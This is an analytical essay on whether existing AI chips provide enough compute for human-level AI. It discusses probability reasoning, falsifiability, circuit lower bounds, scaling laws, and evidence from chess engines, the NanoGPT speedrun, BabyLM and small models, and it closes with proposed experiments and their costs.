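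Whether a group that found the right algorithm could get enough chips also depends on how much compute the algorithm needs for training. Renting twelve H100s for 100 days would cost about $80,000 at the October 2026 price, which a university group could afford. Running millions of copies would cost much more, but a group with a working human-level system would have little trouble finding investors. If training alone required most of the world's chips, the group would have to persuade their owners before it had a working system to show them.

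### The case against

People who expect scale to remain necessary can point to how AI has improved. In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled that around 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because progress depended on ideas. After GPT-3, he wrote, better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", though possibly not forever. If progress keeps coming mainly from scale, the first human-level system will probably come from a larger training run than any so far, even if a method that needs much less compute exists and someone finds it later.

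Dettmers also expects progress to need ever more compute, but he thinks it will soon be unaffordable. He argues that each further improvement takes exponentially more resources, and that chips stopped getting meaningfully better for their price in 2018, apart from one-off gains such as shorter number formats. Epoch AI's figures show performance per dollar still rising by 49% a year, although those one-off gains may explain part of it. But the claim that existing chips are enough doesn't depend on getting better ones. Dettmers's point about memory is more relevant to that claim. He argues that arithmetic is useless if memory can't keep up with it, so part of the idle capacity that Fu hopes to use may not be recoverable.

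Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are among those who expect running costs to prevent wide use. Their estimate of the brain's compute is at least a million times higher than Byrnes's, and a human-level system that cost about $1 million an hour to run would be a scientific curiosity. Byrnes notes that in 2023 anyone could rent eight A100 chips for less than $10 an hour. He argues that even if he had underestimated the requirement tenfold, a system as capable as John von Neumann would still be cheap enough to transform the world. The disagreement is almost entirely about how much a neuron computes.

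Finally, some people think that compute isn't the missing ingredient. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that current AI may lack memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight, but doesn't establish which. In his slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy says that scaling existing models alone is unlikely to achieve AGI. People who hold this view may agree with Byrnes about the hardware. He too thinks that a von Neumann-level AGI needs important new ideas, and that people's main advantage over AI is being able to work out how to do things they don't yet know how to do. People who hold this view disagree with anyone who infers from the number of chips that AGI must be close.

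### Why multiplying the premises misleads

The six premises are clearly not independent, so multiplying their probabilities doesn't give the chance that all six hold. If each has a 50% chance, the product is only 1.6%. But an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would reduce the compute needed for training, allow thousands of experiments, reduce the need for data and let a small group afford the chips.

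Suppose there is a 40% chance that such an algorithm is within reach, in which case each premise is 90% likely, and that otherwise each is only 23% likely. Each premise still has a probability of about 50% overall. But the probability that all six are true is now

0.4 × 0.9⁶ + 0.6 × 0.23⁶ ≈ 21%,

thirteen times the naive answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their figure of under 1% by multiplying a series of such probabilities. They tried to avoid this mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. That is the right method, but it is difficult to apply, because people tend not to raise the later probabilities enough. Someone who has just imagined a cheap human-level algorithm should become much more optimistic about the cost of training and running it.

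A product of probabilities also covers only one route. Existing chips might be enough because someone finds a brain-like algorithm, or because developers make language models far more efficient. If the first route has a 21% chance and the second an independent 15%, the chance that at least one works is 33%. The true chance is probably lower, because the routes are probably not independent: both fail if human-level work takes far more computation than most people think.

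Even after these corrections, the probability that all the premises hold can't exceed that of the least likely one, however strongly they are correlated. Someone who gives a 5% chance that anyone will find a sufficiently efficient algorithm by 2030 can give at most a 5% chance that existing chips will transform the economy by then, unless they know of a route that doesn't need such an algorithm.

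## Can a claim that compute suffices be proved wrong?

The claim that existing chips are enough for human-level AI means that at least one program that fits on those chips is human-level. Finding such a program would prove the claim, but trying a few programs without success doesn't refute it, because that would require ruling out every program that fits on the chips.

The number of possible programs is finite but far too large for anyone to search. The graphics chip in Byrnes's gaming PC has 24 gigabytes of memory, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ bits. It could hold any one of 2 to the power of 1.9 × 10¹¹ programs, a number with about 58 billion digits. All the AI systems ever built are a negligible share of those programs.

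The opposite claim, that this hardware is not enough, is about every program that could run on it. A single program that does the job would refute the claim, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. Proving it would take a lower bound, which is a proof that no program within the hardware's limits can do the job.

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished science from pseudoscience by whether theories can be tested and falsified, as *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019) recounts. By that standard, the pessimist's claim looks more scientific than the optimist's, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

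### Why there is no useful lower bound

Computer scientists who look for lower bounds usually study circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. They ask how many gates a circuit needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n input bits.

Almost every function of n input bits needs a circuit with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, or about 10²⁸ gates when n is 100. This is because there are too few small circuits to compute all the functions. It takes 2ⁿ bits to write down an arbitrary function, one for each possible input. A circuit with s gates takes only about 2s × log₂ s bits to describe, because each gate needs little more than the addresses of its two inputs.

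This argument doesn't identify a single function that is hard to compute. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, note that nobody knows whether any explicit function needs more than 10n gates, even in NP, the large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n in 1984, and over 30 years passed before anyone raised it to 3n plus n/86. Li and Yang then reached 3.1n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) credits Mishra and Santhanam with a 2026 bound of 3.5n, and a paper from the following month credits them with 4n, presumably because they had improved their result in between.

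According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), the best technique for proving how many gates unrestricted circuits need is gate elimination. A mathematician fixes one input bit at a time and counts the gates that become unnecessary. If every step removes at least three gates, a circuit with n inputs must have had at least about 3n. Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, applied the technique to the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of this problem, but Yianni and Allahyar could prove only that it takes at least about 2.4 gates per input bit. Even this improved on the elementary bound for their encoding, which is n − 1 gates because every bit can matter and each gate combines at most two inputs.

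If somebody proved a lower bound of 4n gates for a task with a one-gigabyte input (8 × 10⁹ bits), the task would need at least 3.2 × 10¹⁰ gates. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do that much work in 32 microseconds, even if each FLOP counted as only one gate, so a bound of this kind shows little more than that a machine has to read its input.

Counting gives somewhat better bounds on memory. A system that can recite 9,000 arbitrary books must store them, which takes about half a gigabyte if each book has 500,000 characters and compresses to one bit per character. This is a real lower bound, but a cheap phone can store that much.

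### A claimed proof that learning can't succeed

Anyone who wants to prove a lower bound for "human-level" AI first has to define "human-level" mathematically. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) attempted such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations, and who must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. They claim to prove that this task is intractable, meaning that any attempt to solve it at a realistic level of complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

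Van Rooij and colleagues' proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples with yes-or-no answers and a promise that either a short program predicts all the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver must say which is true. A fast learning method could settle this by training on some of the examples and testing the resulting program on fresh ones. But Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

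*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is mistaken because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, whereas human behavior is highly structured. A method could learn human behavior well and still fail on arbitrary patterns. If we replace "human behavior" with "labels of photographs in ImageNet", the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof therefore shows only that every learning method fails on some examples, which computer scientists already knew.

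One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so some human behavior is as hard to learn as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Guerzhoy replies that people would often need pen and paper to do this, and that the behavior may be easier to learn if the examples include the written steps.

Even a repaired proof wouldn't settle how much compute is enough. Intractability describes how fast the required compute grows as situations become more complex. At the complexity of a person's working life, the requirement could still be 10²⁵ FLOP or 10⁵⁰. Such proofs also usually assume that P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven. It means, roughly, that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that the Earth has already produced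 human-level language through a physical process. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. That is a good reason to doubt a proof of impossibility, but it doesn't show that our chips provide enough compute.

### Is the scaling hypothesis falsifiable?

Many people who think compute is enough, or soon will be, base this on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI becomes more capable as developers train it with more compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of it in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* The weak version is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law of training compute. They consider this easy to falsify, because the error might stop falling, but uninteresting in itself. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls.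 This is the version people care about, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that it isn't falsifiable, because its supporters don't predict which abilities will emerge or when.

The weak version is harder to falsify than they suggest. DeepMind's scaling law includes a loss that even a perfect model would have, so its supporters expect the curve to flatten eventually. If they can choose that minimum after seeing the results, they can explain any flattening. The law can be tested if its constants are fixed in advance. With the values given earlier for the Direct Approach, raising training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP should lower the loss by about 0.04. A fall of only 0.01 would count against the law, though a supporter could still blame poor training, since the law describes what the compute can achieve when the developer uses it well.

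The strong version is easier to make testable. A total can be predictable even when the individual events aren't. A physicist can't predict which atoms of a radioactive element will decay in the next hour but can predict about how many will. Similarly, a supporter of scaling could list 50 tasks that today's best model fails and predict that a model with ten times the compute will pass at least ten of them. That prediction could be proved wrong even though it doesn't specify which tasks the model will pass.

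Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that the choice of measurement can create an apparent jump in ability. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 59%. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore recommend using several metrics and registering predictions before the experiment.

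They also doubt that tests designed for people measure intelligence in machines. That doubt matters less for claims about economic transformation, because an employer who wants the accounts done correctly doesn't need to know whether the system that did them is intelligent in the way a person is.

### Making a vague claim testable

The claim "we already have enough compute for AGI" is almost impossible to prove wrong as it stands, but a few additions would make it testable.

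Anyone who claims that compute suffices first has to say what the system must be able to do. Otherwise they can lower the standard until some chatbot meets it. They might choose 100 office assignments that would each take an experienced worker about a week. They also need independent judges, because they could grade the work too generously themselves. For example, professionals in each field could mark a mix of the system's work and human work without knowing which is which. The system passes if the professionals accept its work at least as often as the human work.

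"Already have" also needs a number, because the world's stock of AI chips more than doubles each year, which makes the same claim much weaker in 2028 than in 2026. A reasonable limit is 10²⁸ FLOP for training, about what OpenAI's chips could have performed in 100 days at the end of 2025.

The limit needs rules for what counts. Suppose, for example, that training a student model takes a thirtieth of its teacher's compute. If only the student's training counted, a student of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would stay within the limit. The count should include the compute used to train any model that taught the system or wrote its training data, as well as all training after the main run. It should be based on the operations the chips performed, not the number they could have performed at peak speed. The compute used to run the system needs its own limit, say eight H100s for no longer than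 a person would take. Otherwise, letting the system try each assignment a thousand times could make up for weak training.

The claim should also specify the permitted methods and data. If it covers only transformers trained on existing text and then by reinforcement learning, a failure is evidence against that specific claim, whereas an author who allows any method can always say that the right one is still to come. The data rules should exclude the test assignments and anything close to them, or the system could pass from memory. The rules should also forbid human help during the test.

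With any method allowed, only a date can make the claim fail. The full version might read:

> By December 31, 2030, some developer will have trained a system, by any method, using at most 10²⁸ FLOP, counting every stage of training and every model that taught it or produced its data. The system will complete 100 week-long office assignments it has not seen before, without human help, at least as fast as a person and on at most eight H100s. Professionals who don't know who did the work will accept the system's work at least as often as they accept experienced workers' work.

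The author could still say that nobody really tried. They can rule out this excuse by agreeing that the claim fails even if nobody really tried, or by stating beforehand how much effort counts as trying.

This precision makes the claim much more demanding. The original was about what the hardware can do, but the new one also requires people to find the method, build the system and have it tested by 2030, so it can fail even if the hardware is sufficient. Suppose the author is 60% sure that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough and thinks that, if it is, there is a 30% chance that somebody will demonstrate it by then. They should give the full claim only an 18% chance.

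### When the algorithm may be at fault

If 2030 passes without a success, the author's belief that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough should fall, but not by much:

0.6 × 0.7 ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4) ≈ 51%.

They expected a 70% chance of failure even if the hardware was sufficient, so the failure is hardly surprising. If they had been 90% sure that people would find a method by 2030 given sufficient hardware, the same failure would reduce their belief that the hardware was sufficient from 60% to 13%. How much a failure counts against the claim therefore depends on how likely someone was to succeed if the hardware was sufficient.

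A claim that compute suffices is hard to prove wrong, because a training run tests the compute, the algorithm, the data and the code all at once. If the result is disappointing, we can't tell from it which of these was inadequate. An article in Scientific American goes further and argues that falsification can't work even in principle, because an experimental result is never a simple fact taken directly from nature. That seems too strong as a general rule.

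Better algorithms have changed judgments about how much compute is enough. A researcher who knew only LSTMs, for example, would have greatly overestimated the compute a transformer needs for the same result. Sometimes a model does poorly because of the software around it. Dettmers raised a small model's score on SWE-bench by fixing that software.

A hundred failed experiments would be considerable evidence that the compute is too small if they used unrelated methods. But slightly different transformers might all fail for the same reason, so a hundred of those failures would be little more evidence than a few.

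### Changing one's mind without a refutation

Failures can still change how likely each possible requirement is. To use invented numbers, suppose someone knows only that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ effective FLOP, and spreads their belief evenly over those 17 orders of magnitude. Developers then train systems with up to 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and none is human-level.

If those attempts completely rule out the first three orders of magnitude, the 3/17 probability assigned to them is spread evenly over the remaining 14, and each of those rises from 1/17 to 1/14. The last column shows the result if even a sufficient budget would have had only a 50% chance of producing a success, which makes the failed attempts less conclusive.

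| Requirement, in effective FLOP | Before | After conclusive failures | After less conclusive failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| 10²⁹ to 10⁴¹ | 71% | 86% | 77% |

Conclusive failures raise the probability from 12% to 14% that the next two orders of magnitude of compute will be enough. But they also raise the median requirement from about 3 × 10³² to 10³⁴ FLOP, so neither change alone shows whether the failures were good or bad news for short timelines.

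The update is larger for people who began with more confidence. Someone who had put 60% on the first three orders of magnitude would have to move all of it elsewhere. If they had spread the other 40% evenly over the remaining orders, their probability for the next two would rise from about 6% to 14%. No observation has refuted the claim that some undiscovered algorithm needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, but this person should now think it much less likely that developers will find one soon.

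### Forecasting questions and bets

People who write forecasting questions have to define their terms in advance, but the questions that are easy to settle are rarely about whether there is enough compute. For example, the tournament questions on Cotra's inputs covered the price of compute and the cost of the largest training run. *AI 2027*'s projection of 100 million H100e by December 2027 is about the supply of chips. Someone could forecast all of these perfectly and still not know how much compute a human-level system needs.

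Byrnes cited a more relevant Metaculus question: how many FLOP/s will a human-level system use five years after the first demonstration of one? Nobody can settle it until those five years have passed. If human-level AI never arrives, the people who thought the requirement was out of reach will never get credit. The answer also depends on whether the judges count the chips' peak speed or the speed the system achieves, and on which number format they choose. The company that owns the most efficient system may keep its details secret.

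Secrecy is a problem for bets on training compute too. Suppose two people bet on whether a system trained with less than 10²⁸ FLOP will pass the test above. A system passes, its developer doesn't disclose the training compute, and outside analysts estimate it at 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, give or take a factor of two. Both sides could plausibly claim to have won. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance whose estimate to accept, and to cancel the bet if that estimate is within a factor of two of the limit.

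Someone who wins a bet on transformative AI may find that money matters much less to them by then, so the odds they accept beforehand can understate their confidence. To avoid this, the doubter can pay first, giving the believer $100 now in return for a larger sum in 2031 if the claim has failed. Ignoring interest, a believer who gives the claim an 18% chance should accept any repayment below $122, because 0.82 × $122 is about $100. A doubter who gives it a 5% chance should want more than $105. At $115, both expect to gain, though the doubter has to trust the believer to still have the money in 2031.

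## Which experiments and observations test such claims?

Nobody can check whether existing chips are enough for human-level AI until somebody writes the software. For some narrower tasks the software already exists, so researchers can look for the oldest computer that could have run it well enough to do the task.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how much hardware a better program would have needed to play at Kasparov's level. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016, could examine, which imitates running it on a slower computer. He simulated 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish against slower versions of itself and older programs. Kasparov's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing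 strength, was about 2,850. Stockfish fell to that level at 68 million instructions per second, slightly below the 70 million that an Intel 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, could run.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke replaced general speed ratings with measurements of Stockfish's actual speed on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level on a home computer until about 2006, so the hardware was fast enough roughly ten years before the software was good enough.

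Hippke's own figures may allow a date much earlier than 1997. Stockfish had a rating of 2,802 when it examined 68,300 positions per move and 2,977 when it examined 136,500, so reaching Kasparov's level takes roughly 80,000 positions per move. A 386 processor from 1989 examined about 1,000 positions per second, so it would need about 80 seconds per move, and players in a serious match have two or three minutes. Hippke seems to have arrived at 1997 by allowing about one second per move. But he gave every simulated machine the same memory, which a real 386 would have lacked, and ratings from games between computers aren't exactly comparable with human ratings. Any date from 1989 to 1997 looks defensible.

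Hippke also tried the reverse experiment, running old programs on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, modern Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, which shows that Rebel is worse but not by how much. He learned more by comparing two versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while good home processors became only eight times faster. He attributes 50% to 70% of the gain in strength to better algorithms, although he tested only fast games.

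Chess is a clear case of a compute overhang, but only for running the program. Stockfish's developers test changes by having the program play thousands of quick games, so developing it took far more compute than one player needs to run it. A 1994 desktop may have been fast enough to run a program that could beat Kasparov, while the computers available to chess programmers then were too slow to develop one.

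Whenever software improves, some older machine turns out to have been sufficient, so the size of the overhang in chess is more informative than its existence. Hippke estimated the overhang at a factor of 100 to 1,000 and suspected that it would stay below 1,000, because any program can do only so much on a very slow machine. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on 1990s hardware, and larger networks may not run on such machines at all.

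### A neural network from 1989

In 2022, Karpathy did a similar experiment with machine learning, rebuilding a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original was one of the first neural networks trained in the modern way to have a practical use. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

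The original images are lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy of the 1989 network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He then added later inventions:

| Change | Errors |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| A standard modern measure of error | 87 |
| A modern optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | 72 |
| Shifting the training images slightly, with more passes through them | 43 |
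| Randomly switching off parts of the network, simpler units and still more passes | 32 |

Thirty-three years of research therefore cut errors by about 60% without making the network slower to use. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989. With seven times as many training images as well, errors fell to 24.

After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a small transformer with about the same number of parameters, but it couldn't match the older design. Many other inventions since 1989 help only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

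Karpathy's experiment counts against the strongest claims that there is already enough compute. The 1989 run took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and later ideas got better results from that amount of compute on the same task but didn't make it enough for a language model. However, Karpathy spent little time on the problem and kept the basic design, so a different kind of algorithm might do better. His experiment also doesn't show how close today's compute budgets are to a similar ceiling.

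### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, which Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 reached in 45 minutes. That reproduction used roughly a millionth of the compute of DeepSeek's V4 run.

By January 2025 the record was three minutes, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). An AI system described in *Aster* (2026) lowered it from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in February 2026. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds, which three Yale students had reached after dozens of failed experiments. By October the record was 39.9 seconds, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) claimed to have cut it to 6.7 seconds, 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

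In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the speedrun's first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by where their techniques came from. Techniques taken from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, techniques that contestants substantially adapted for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the speedrun for 1.6. (The factors multiply to about 31, allowing for rounding.) Most of the early progress came from applying what researchers elsewhere already knew, but a third of the records after the first 20 used new inventions.

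The most important invention was Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later used it. Some ideas found in small experiments therefore also work at a scale many thousands of times larger, which weakens the argument that only frontier-scale experiments are worth running.

Hans Gundlach's *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds that the speedrun's improvements save almost as much compute in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as in one with 124 million. But both models are tiny by current standards, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, doesn't expect all of the improvements to work in larger ones.

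Brunborg's record is harder to interpret. His method retrieves hints based on n-grams (runs of consecutive tokens) while the model trains. These hints presumably help the model predict familiar phrases, so it has less to learn for itself. This may lower the loss without giving a large model much new ability.

The 31-fold gain also looks faster than it was. Over the speedrun's first two years it comes to about sixfold a year, but many of the imported techniques date from before 2024. Gundlach measures from GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets 1.6-fold a year with the size of the model and the data held fixed. Comparing costs gives a similar result. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019, and according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, a slightly better model cost $73 to train in January 2026. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about 11 times cheaper per operation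 between 2019 and 2024. Dividing the 600-fold fall in cost by 11 leaves a factor of about 55 for better data, algorithms and use of the chips, or 1.8-fold a year.

### What the speedrun's discoveries cost

The speedrun also provides a rare measure of how much work it takes to find an improvement. In July 2026 METR estimated that a further 1% gain costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this assumes 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speedup would take about 350 steps of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. The true cost was probably lower, since the early gains were easier.

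Experiments to improve a training run can use far more compute than the run itself. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week search by AI agents in a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer. The agents cut the step count by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 hours, so the search used roughly 10,000 times the compute of one run.

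People have since lowered the record to 2,600. In a later experiment without internet access, Prime Intellect found large differences between AI models, but no agent discovered a fundamentally new method. If the same ratio of search compute to training compute held for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the search would take 10²⁹ FLOP, about what all the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do in 100 days. Laboratories avoid using that much compute by experimenting on smaller models, which works only for ideas that still help in larger models, as Muon does.

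### Learning from a child's share of words

While the speedrun limits hardware, the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text. Contestants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by early adolescence, or on at most 10 million in a smaller category. DeepSeek trained V4 on hundreds of thousands of times as much text as the 100-million-word limit allows.

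As starting points, the organizers supply ordinary language models trained on the same text. They test whether entries can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and answer questions about short passages. The first winner, a modified version of the language model BERT, outscored models trained on trillions of words, but the tests cover only a small part of what a teenager can do with language. Many contestants tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first, which mostly didn't help.

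Contestants can also use a lot of compute on a small dataset by training on the same text many times. After the 2024 round, the organizers found that entries trained with more FLOP generally scored higher, and in 2025 they limited contestants to ten passes through the data. Q Labs runs a contest called Slowrun that fixes the data and keeps separate records for different amounts of compute, including one track with almost no compute limit.

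These contests bear most directly on the idea that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person. If a BabyLM entry could hold a sensible conversation and then learn algebra from a textbook, that would be strong evidence that a learning algorithm that efficient exists. The results so far are only weak evidence that such an algorithm isn't easy to find, because most entrants are small academic teams, and a child also learns from seeing, touching and being corrected.

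### Developers with fewer chips

Export controls create a natural experiment, because Chinese laboratories have skilled researchers but much less access to advanced chips. They have still stayed fairly close to the leaders. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged Kimi K2.6 to be roughly level with GPT-5, which was then nine months old. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls threefold a year, a developer nine months behind needs a little under half as much as the leader did. At the catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year that the MIRI researcher estimated, it needs between an eighth and a twentieth. So we should expect a competent follower with less compute to be about nine months behind, even without an extraordinary algorithm that makes chips unimportant.

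A general comparison can also miss differences on harder work. In Prime Intellect's second speedrun experiment, which included the newer Chinese model Kimi K3, two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, did far better than the rest. A single experiment can't show whether their advantage came from more compute, better data or something else.

The natural experiment is also flawed because Chinese companies can buy smuggled chips or rent computers abroad, and they seldom disclose all the compute they use. As followers, they have other advantages, including being able to train on richer laboratories' outputs. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #192*, listed massive fraudulent distillation among the news of October 2026, along with a flaw that OpenAI had fixed in its API. A follower's success is therefore better evidence of the compute needed for training once others have shown how to do it than of the compute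 needed for discovery.

The evidence that there is already enough compute would be much stronger if a laboratory with a small fraction of the leaders' compute reached an important ability before they did, without using their models. If laboratories with less compute instead went from months to years behind as the leaders added chips, that would suggest that ideas can't replace compute for long.

### Small models that match large ones

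GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. OpenAI's more capable gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion per token, so it needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. It also fits in the memory of a gaming PC, which GPT-3 does not. Hardware that people already owned in 2020 could therefore have run a much more capable model than any that existed then, just as a 486 can run Stockfish, a much later chess engine.

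Training the small model took about as much compute as training GPT-3, so its size doesn't show that it would have been easy to create in 2020. If a model is distilled, the compute used to train its teacher counts too. But running the small model doesn't require repeating that work, so distillation is only a minor complication for claims about running AI on existing chips.

Models trained without a teacher avoid the problem. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained from scratch to solve puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the model must apply to a new grid. The model solved about 76% of a public set, with two attempts per puzzle. Cognizant compares this score to those of models with billions or even trillions of parameters. Training and answering took a little over four hours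 on one H100.

At 40% utilization, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of DeepSeek's V4 run. So savings as large as Trask considers plausible do occur on at least one task. However, Cognizant built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the model and trained it only on such puzzles. The model solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind. Much of the saving probably comes from leaving out everything else that a language model learns, which someone who wants to build human-level AI can't do.

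### What would count against sufficiency?

Each test concerns only some of the things that "enough" can mean, and none could refute sufficiency outright.

| Test | Enough to do what? | Result so far | Result that would count against sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern chess programs on old computers | Run one system | A home computer from 1997 or earlier could match Kasparov | New programs need nearly as much hardware as old ones to play equally well |
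| Later methods on the 1989 network | Run and train one system | 60% fewer errors, with four times the training | Later ideas help only with a larger network, as Karpathy found after the first gains |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a system and discover the method | 33-fold faster by May 2026, and a claimed 400-fold by October | Records stall, or the new ideas fail in larger models |
| BabyLM | Train a system on little data | Good grammar, but nothing close to a teenager's abilities | Years of serious effort bring gains only with more text or compute |
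| Developers with fewer chips | Train a system and discover the method | One leading Chinese model was about nine months behind | The gap widens steadily as the difference in compute grows |
| Small models matching large ones | Run one system, and train it if no teacher was needed | Far less compute per token than GPT-3 for better results | Small models match large ones only on old or narrow tests |

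None of these tests shows whether existing chips could run enough copies of an AI system to transform the economy. The same chips can run more copies of a smaller model, but only trials in actual jobs can show how much those copies would accomplish.

### Experiments worth running

Some useful experiments would cost less than a million dollars. The prices below assume that an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

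The first experiment would repeat Karpathy's time travel exercise with a language model. Researchers would train the best model they could with GPT-3's original 3 × 10²³ FLOP, using only text written before 2021. This cutoff would exclude text written by later AI models and most leaked test questions. The final run would take about 208,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $570,000. If the result were close to a 2026 model, 2020 hardware would have been far more capable than anyone knew at the time. If it were only somewhat better than GPT-3, much of the apparent progress since then must have come from larger training runs, newer data or teacher models.

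A second experiment would test whether the speedrun's inventions work in larger models. Researchers could choose 20 of them and, at each of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, train one model with each invention and one with none. The largest runs would cost about $19,000 each and the whole set about $440,000. The results would show whether the compute savings shrink, hold or grow as training compute increases a hundredfold, though 10²² FLOP is still a thousandth of DeepSeek's V4 run.

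A laboratory could measure the effect of teachers by training two identical small models with the same compute, one on text written by people and one on a larger model's outputs. With 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, each run would take about 10²³ FLOP and cost just under $200,000, excluding the cost of producing the larger model's text. If the two models performed equally well, small models would be much better evidence of how much compute training needs.

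The most informative test, and the most expensive, would be for a well-staffed laboratory to accept a fixed compute budget for years and publish its targets in advance. If 50 researchers had 1,000 H100s for five years, renting the chips would cost about $120 million. Salaries and other expenses, at $1 million a year for each researcher, would bring the total to $370 million. That is about 4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

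A 100-day run on all of these chips would provide 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how much compute a developer using 2026 methods would need to match the laboratory's final model, depending on how fast the laboratory improves its methods.

| Improvement per year | Gain over five years | Equivalent training run with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 10-fold | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 240-fold | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
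| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The first two outcomes would be fairly easy to recognise, because the largest training runs of 2026 are probably around 10²⁷ FLOP. The third would be a model better than any existing one, trained on a cluster that a university consortium could afford.

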